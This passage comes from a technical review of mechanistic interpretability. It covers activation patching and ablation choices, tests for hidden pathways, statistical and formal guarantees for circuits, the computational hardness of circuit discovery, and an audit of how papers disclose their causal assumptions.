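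They then made the search harder by excluding the direction that an ordinary search finds, along with one or more of the directions in which activations vary most. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from other directions. With one of the main directions excluded, the search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, but the test flagged none of the 2,232 successes. A more likely explanation for these successes is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

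The result was different in Qwen2.5-7B, where the test flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the pronoun task, it flagged 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, respectively. In all these cases, the edit was at the last token and pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen describe them only as candidates. Later layers may respond to the clamping itself, as they do to ablations, and make an edit seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The search that produced these successes also worked on only about 6% of verb examples, so the results don't suggest that 30% of ordinary edits in Qwen2.5-7B are misleading.

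In a control experiment on models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used pathways pushing individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of in-range values. The clean results for GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against the first kind of pathway but almost no evidence against the second. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention heads or at other positions. In the two largest models, it checks only every second MLP layer.

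### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers can choose an ablation's replacement value in advance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors the component's average activation or its activation on another input (resampling), because both keep the model closer to its usual states. However, these replacements remove only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are English sentences, whatever the component contributes to English in general may remain. They are therefore useful for studying one narrow task, but not for finding out whether the model needs the component at all.

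*Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses *deletion* for the loss of information about the current input and *spoofing* for the harm from false information. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average. No replacement that doesn't depend on the current input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average damage can't be lower than that of its best constant.

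The middle column compares the methods on h₂ in the network that computes y = h₁ − 2h₂, where h₂ is 1 on one of the four inputs and 0 on the others. Replacing h₂ with a constant a changes the output by 2(h₂ − a), and the column gives the average square of this change. The last column comes from an experiment on GPT-2 small in which the model has to pick the right name. It shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median attention head or MLP.

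| Replacement | Average squared change, small network | Damage from optimal ablation as a share, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.75 | 33.0% |
| Activation from a random input | 1.5 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.75 | 100% |

Resampling does the most damage in the small network even though it uses only natural values of h₂, because it often supplies the wrong one. The best constant for h₂ is its average, 0.25, which it never takes naturally. Optimal ablation therefore reduces false information without necessarily keeping the network in a natural state. It also requires training; *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits a separate constant for each component with up to 1,000 training steps.

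The choice between zeros and averages doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for arithmetic word problems. The score on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zeros and accepted that the results show only what happens when a head's contribution is completely removed.

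### Larger patches bring in more of the rest of the network

Copying an activation from another real input avoids arbitrary values, but the result depends on how different the two inputs are. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions of patching: *noising*, which copies a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean one, and *denoising*, which does the reverse.

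Suppose a component M and the rest of the network B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is M × B, noising M changes the output from 1 to 0, while denoising M leaves it at 0. Someone who used only noising would conclude that M produces the whole output, and someone who used only denoising would conclude that M does nothing. If the output is instead the larger of M and B, these conclusions are reversed.

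The effect measured by noising minus the effect measured by denoising is called the interaction effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, when the later computation is smooth,

|interaction| ≤ (change in M) × (change in B) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

In the M × B example, if both numbers are d on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the interaction is d², so a pair of prompts half as far apart would give a quarter of the interaction. In GPT-2 small, the researchers moved each of six attention heads gradually from its clean activation to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

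Interaction effects can be large. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that copies the right name had an effect of 2.575 by denoising, the largest of all 144 heads. Its effect by noising was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth, because the interaction was −2.281.

Using similar prompts reduces the problem. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt in the name task used three different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

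But patching between similar prompts can miss components that matter. The name task depends partly on heads that detect a repeated name. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, it still repeats a name, so patching these heads changes little. All four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, then drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads, though one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

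### Moving edits back towards natural activations

Another approach is to correct the edit after making it. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of model often used to generate images, on 1 billion activations from one layer of a language model. They add random noise to an edited activation, then use the diffusion model to remove it. The result looks more like a natural activation but keeps much of the intended change. With this correction, steering produced more fluent text at the same strength of the intended concept.

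Training the diffusion model took up to 5.6 days on one high-end processor. Adding more noise corrects more of the unnatural part but also removes more of the original edit, so the experiment no longer tests exactly the change the researcher made. The model treats each token separately, so it can't detect an unnatural combination across tokens. Above all, Liu and Chen show that an activation can be close to natural ones and still work through the wrong pathway.

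When researchers know the shape that natural activations form, they can use a simpler correction and steer along that shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. Steering along a straight line made the model's probabilities jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes favour unrelated words. Steering along the fitted loop shifted the probabilities through Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers had to fit a separate curve for each task, using concepts whose order they already knew.

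Grant and colleagues instead changed the training of distributed alignment search. For each swap, they found natural activations with the values the swap was meant to produce. If a swap should give "first number 4, second number 7", for instance, the target is the average activation on inputs with those two numbers. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the edited activation ĥ and this target h*, as well as any difference in direction:

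loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this loss brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the loss restricted to the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary training. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on.

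The method needs natural examples of the intended combination. The data for the language model contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate an input for each swap. They also warn that smaller divergence reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

### What natural edits can't distinguish

Sometimes no natural example exists, and staying close to natural states can destroy the information the edit was meant to provide. For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ both copy x. Setting h₁ to 0 when x = 1 shows whether the output is h₁, h₂ or their average. But if we project the edited state, (0, 1), onto the line where h₁ = h₂, it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and all three networks output 0.5, so we can no longer tell which one we have. The same problem arises with the rival functions that Guo and colleagues constructed, which all agree on natural states.

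Methods that score input features face the same trade-off. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* changes features independently but discards combinations that fall outside the natural data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, are 0 or 1 equally often, and the output is x₁. On the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. If the unnatural combinations are included, x₁ gets the full 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, but if they are discarded, each gets 0.25, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

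Tests of later activity, such as clamping, avoid some of this loss because they allow an unnatural state at the point of the edit. In the networks that output h₁ or h₂, setting h₁ to 0 gives an output of 0 or 1. Both values occur naturally, so such a test would accept this edit, which tells the two networks apart. But the network that outputs the average then gives 0.5, which never occurs naturally, so a test based on natural ranges could reject the edit even though it works through a connection that the network always uses.

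## What formal guarantees white-box access can give

Even the best checks for misleading edits sometimes fail, but researchers who can run edits or read the weights can also prove some statements about a network. Some of these proofs bound an average over many tests, and others cover every input or every edit in a stated region.

### Bounding an average

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 interchange interventions, and the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction in 950 of them. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 95% on those swaps, but the researcher wants to know the accuracy over all the swaps that could have been sampled. Asiaee treats this as estimating an average from a sample.

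The researcher first has to define the average by choosing a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of edits, such as "pick a random donor input and swap each unit with probability 0.1". Each test gets a score Y between 0 and 1, which here is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The target is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with the input X drawn from D and the edit I from Π

Suppose the tests are independent draws from D and Π, and the researcher chose their number n in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the observed average then lies within

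√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043, so the researcher can be 95% confident that the accuracy is between 90.7% and 99.3%. The inequality allows for any scores between 0 and 1. When every score is exactly 0 or 1, as here, an exact calculation gives the narrower range of about 93.5% to 96.3%.

Neither range is valid for a researcher who looks at the results after every test and stops as soon as the lower limit passes 90%. Each look has its own chance of error, and these chances accumulate. Asiaee's simplest solution is to divide the 5% among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of

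δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the testing goes on, so there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains θ. But the margin is wider. After 1,000 tests it is 0.095, which puts the lower limit at only 85.5%. If 95% of the swaps kept succeeding, the researcher would need about 4,200 tests to show that the accuracy is above 90%, compared with about 740 if they had fixed the number in advance.

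Another method usually needs far fewer tests. For each possible value m of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher can therefore rule out every m whose gambler reaches 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, the gamblers betting against wrong values reach it after few tests.

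Asiaee tested both methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The proposed simplification kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and the edits swapped each of these units with probability 0.1. The original and simplified networks agreed about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to show that they agree more than 90% of the time, and the simpler method needed 1,141. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, tested on picking the right name, 102 runs were enough to show that patching recovers more than 90% of the normal behaviour on average. This score counts an overshoot as a perfect recovery, so a high average could include patches that went too far.

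The guarantee applies only to the chosen D and Π. When the edits swapped each unit with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same simplification of the digit network agreed with the original only 69% of the time. Failures may also be concentrated on particular inputs or edits. A researcher who suspects which edits fail can test more of them and give each one less weight, which leaves the target average unchanged. This helps find failures, but it can increase the number of tests needed to confirm a good result, as it did for the digit network, from 64 to 131.

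The same formulas apply to a probe's error rate on recordings, so statistical guarantees aren't special to edits. But Guo and colleagues proved that recordings can be compatible with every possible effect of an edit, and in that case they can't give such a range for the effect. Asiaee also points out that the method gives only a reliable average. The researcher still has to show that a high average means the network runs the proposed algorithm.

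### Certifying a circuit over a region

A bound on an average allows some failures. To rule them out, researchers can use neural-network verification, in which a program works out from the weights what the network can do on any input in a given region.

Suppose a network computes y = h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a circuit keeps only h₁ and holds h₂ at 0. On the input (1, 0), both output 1. If x₁ and x₂ each vary by up to 0.1 around that input, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2 and the two outputs can differ by up to 0.4. The largest difference occurs at (1.1, 0.1), where the network outputs 0.8 and the circuit outputs 1.2. If x₁ and x₂ vary by the same amount around (0, 0), x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most −0.8, so h₂ is always 0 and the circuit matches the network exactly for every input in the region.

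In larger networks, ranges calculated this way soon become too wide to be useful. A verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular unit is on or off, and bounds each case separately. For a ReLU network, this can settle any such question in principle, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used such a verifier to search for circuits. They join the network to a copy that contains only the candidate circuit and feed both the same input. The search removes components one at a time, and it accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the two scores for the correct class stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout the region. They compared this with a search that checks the scores only on sample images.

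| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, checked on samples | Average circuit size, proved | Sample-checked circuits that hold throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

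On the photographs, verifying a circuit by proof took about 50 minutes on average, while checking one on samples took a fraction of a second. But most of the circuits checked on samples failed on some inputs near the images the researchers had used to find them.

The proofs cover small regions. Each one covers only three images and slightly altered versions of them, which for the digits differ by at most 0.01 per pixel. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the proved circuits contained nearly 29 of the 31 neurons on average. A circuit that leaves out about two neurons hardly simplifies the network, so a circuit guaranteed over a wide region may explain little.

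The verifier can also check a circuit against a whole range of edits, in which the components outside the circuit take any activations that some input in the region produces, rather than being held at zero. Among circuits found by setting those components to zero, 38% to 58% met this stricter standard, depending on the task, as did 33% to 63% of circuits found with average activations. The proof doesn't depend on a single replacement value, but it also doesn't keep the network in natural states, because it combines the circuit's activations on one image with other components' activations on another. The guarantee therefore covers the whole function from activations to output, including combinations of activations that the network may never produce.

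### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes it possible to prove its accuracy over all inputs with a shorter proof than running it on every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running each model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves that the models are right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

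They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers barely matters. The table shows the guarantees from proofs that use progressively more of this explanation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
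| Treat the model's pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention mixes the contributions of the four numbers. If the model is right on all the related inputs that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the full input, so there are far fewer cases to check. The shorter proofs avoid checking even these cases by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most damaging value.

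Worst-case assumptions give loose bounds because they ignore how the parts of a network vary together. In the network that computes h₁ − 2h₂, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 1 on the four ordinary inputs. These two facts alone guarantee only that the output is at least −2. The true minimum is 0, because h₂ is 1 only when h₁ is 2. A proof that uses this relation recovers the exact minimum.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation makes the proof assume more, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the guarantee to grade explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues showed that even a wrong algorithm can get a perfect interchange-intervention score if the map is flexible enough.

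The main obstacle to longer calculations is that small errors build up. When the researchers replaced several matrices with simple approximations, the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

Later studies extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied models that combine symmetries of shapes such as the tetrahedron, and for a substantial fraction of them it proved accuracy guarantees close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for an MLP layer, a component missing from the transformers in the first study. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026) still described writing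 each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models.

### Whether the edits or the weights do the work

The verifier proves its guarantees about replaced activations for infinitely many edits without running them one by one. Gradients also predict the effects of small changes without any edit. In Guo and colleagues' fairest comparison, they predicted the correct sign of the effect for all 380 features.

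Running edits, by contrast, gives no worst-case guarantee by itself unless the edits cover every possibility, as they did in the hand-built equality network with 81 inputs. Suppose an analyst runs the network that computes h₁ − 2h₂ on the input (1, 1) and sets h₂ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The outputs are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which lie on a straight line. But a network whose output had an extra bump for h₂ between 0.6 and 0.61 would give the same five outputs. More edits would narrow the gaps between the tested values but not eliminate them.

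An analyst who knows how fast the output can change can bound it between the tested values. Every value of h₂ between 0 and 1 is within 0.125 of a tested one, so if the output never changes by more than 2 per unit of h₂, it stays within 0.25 of the output at the nearest tested value. That limit has to come from the weights or from an assumption. An analyst who has the weights can also read the rule from them without making the five edits. For a layer of 30 units, testing every combination of five values per unit would take about 10²¹ edits, which is too many to run.

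*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much a finite test can miss, though it involves removing inputs and not internal parts. A classifier reads images of digits divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but it takes 15 to do so over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Most of those combinations probably don't look like digits, so 11 blocks may be enough in practice, but not if the predictions must be preserved for any input. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could establish that 15 are needed by comparing its branches, without trying every combination.

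Worst-case guarantees depend mainly on knowing the weights, whereas statistical guarantees require running randomly chosen edits, which can be done without seeing the weights. A company could let an outside auditor choose the distributions of inputs and edits and submit the tests through an interface, but the auditor would have to trust the company to run the edits as described.

### Why full access may still not be enough

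Someone who has a network's weights and can run any edit has all the information about the network, but computing an answer from it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the necessary computation grows with the size of a plain layered network.

It is NP-complete to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on one input when everything else is set to zero. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit, but no method can find one efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A network with 31 neurons has about 2 billion subsets to consider, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

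The problem is probably harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out disagreement on every input. This version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a data set often fail elsewhere.

They obtained similar results for other common questions:

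| Question about a network and one input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does removing some small set of neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Does patching some small set of neurons produce the output of another run? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any small set of neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the group is small |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Efficient |

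Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the hard questions easy in general. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

The third question matters for backup components, which single ablations miss. An analyst can test all of the roughly one million subsets of a group of 20 neurons, but testing every subset of 100 neurons is infeasible.

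The last question is easy because a simple search can answer it. The full network reproduces the output, and we can assume that the empty one doesn't. If we list the neurons in any order and remove them one after another, the circuit must stop working at some point. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The result is a working circuit that fails if one particular neuron is removed, but all its other neurons may be superfluous. One well-known search method removes one component at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes gives interesting results partly because it is well suited to this easier problem.

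Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a search that removes components one at a time keeps components it doesn't need. The network computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, with a separate unit for each term. Removing any single unit changes the output for positive x, so the search keeps all three, even though removing the first two together would not change the output.

They prove that a one-at-a-time search can't get stuck in this way under two conditions. The verifier must cover both inputs and replaced activations, and combining part of one natural state with the rest of another must always give a natural state. Few trained networks are likely to meet the second condition exactly. Even the network that detects whether exactly one input is on doesn't meet it, since no input gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.

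These hardness results concern worst-case networks, and trained ones may be easier to analyze. Programs for solving NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and Hadad and colleagues used one to calculate a minimum size for circuits in the digit network. Some of the circuits they found were exactly that size, so they are the smallest possible when the conditions of the proof hold. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the problem easier, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

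### The assumptions behind a causal claim

More computing power wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. A proof that a circuit matches a network everywhere in a region doesn't rule out a second circuit that matches equally well. A real, precisely measured patching effect can still come from a dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state the assumptions that lead from such results to a claim about a mechanism. For activation patching, they list three:

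- The components under test account for all the pathways behind the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The measured quantity, such as one name's lead over another, captures the behaviour of interest.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have to assume that the learned dictionary contains the network's own features and not just one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

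Their main audit covered ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper for the kind of claim its abstract made, the assumptions in its main text, any attempt to test them, and whether it treated a good score as sufficient support for a causal claim. Six papers discussed some identification assumptions, but none had a section on them. Three papers partly tested an assumption, and none fully tested one. Five treated a good score as sufficient, and three partly did. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are about how such scores can mislead.

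Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers treated a score as sufficient, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements between the coders. This was most common in work on sparse autoencoders (six of six papers under the stricter rule) and least common in work on activation patching (two of seven), where researchers have argued about illusions for longer.

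The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they couldn't have found a section on assumptions in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu also examined the main text of ten papers, which gives better evidence that these sections are missing, but they chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They acknowledge both limits.

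They propose a rule modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally explain what allows them to infer it. A paper on interpretability would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
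4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or describe a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

One objection is that authors would copy standard paragraphs to satisfy reviewers. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for concrete ways an assumption could be false.

In the example with 950 successful swaps, the range from 90.7% to 99.3% would not meet the rule. Researchers would also have to state which inputs and edits the range covers, why they restricted the map between network and algorithm as they did, and why they believe the swaps work through pathways that are active in ordinary runs. They could check this last assumption with Liu and Chen's clamping test, but they would have to mention that it misses some hidden pathways.
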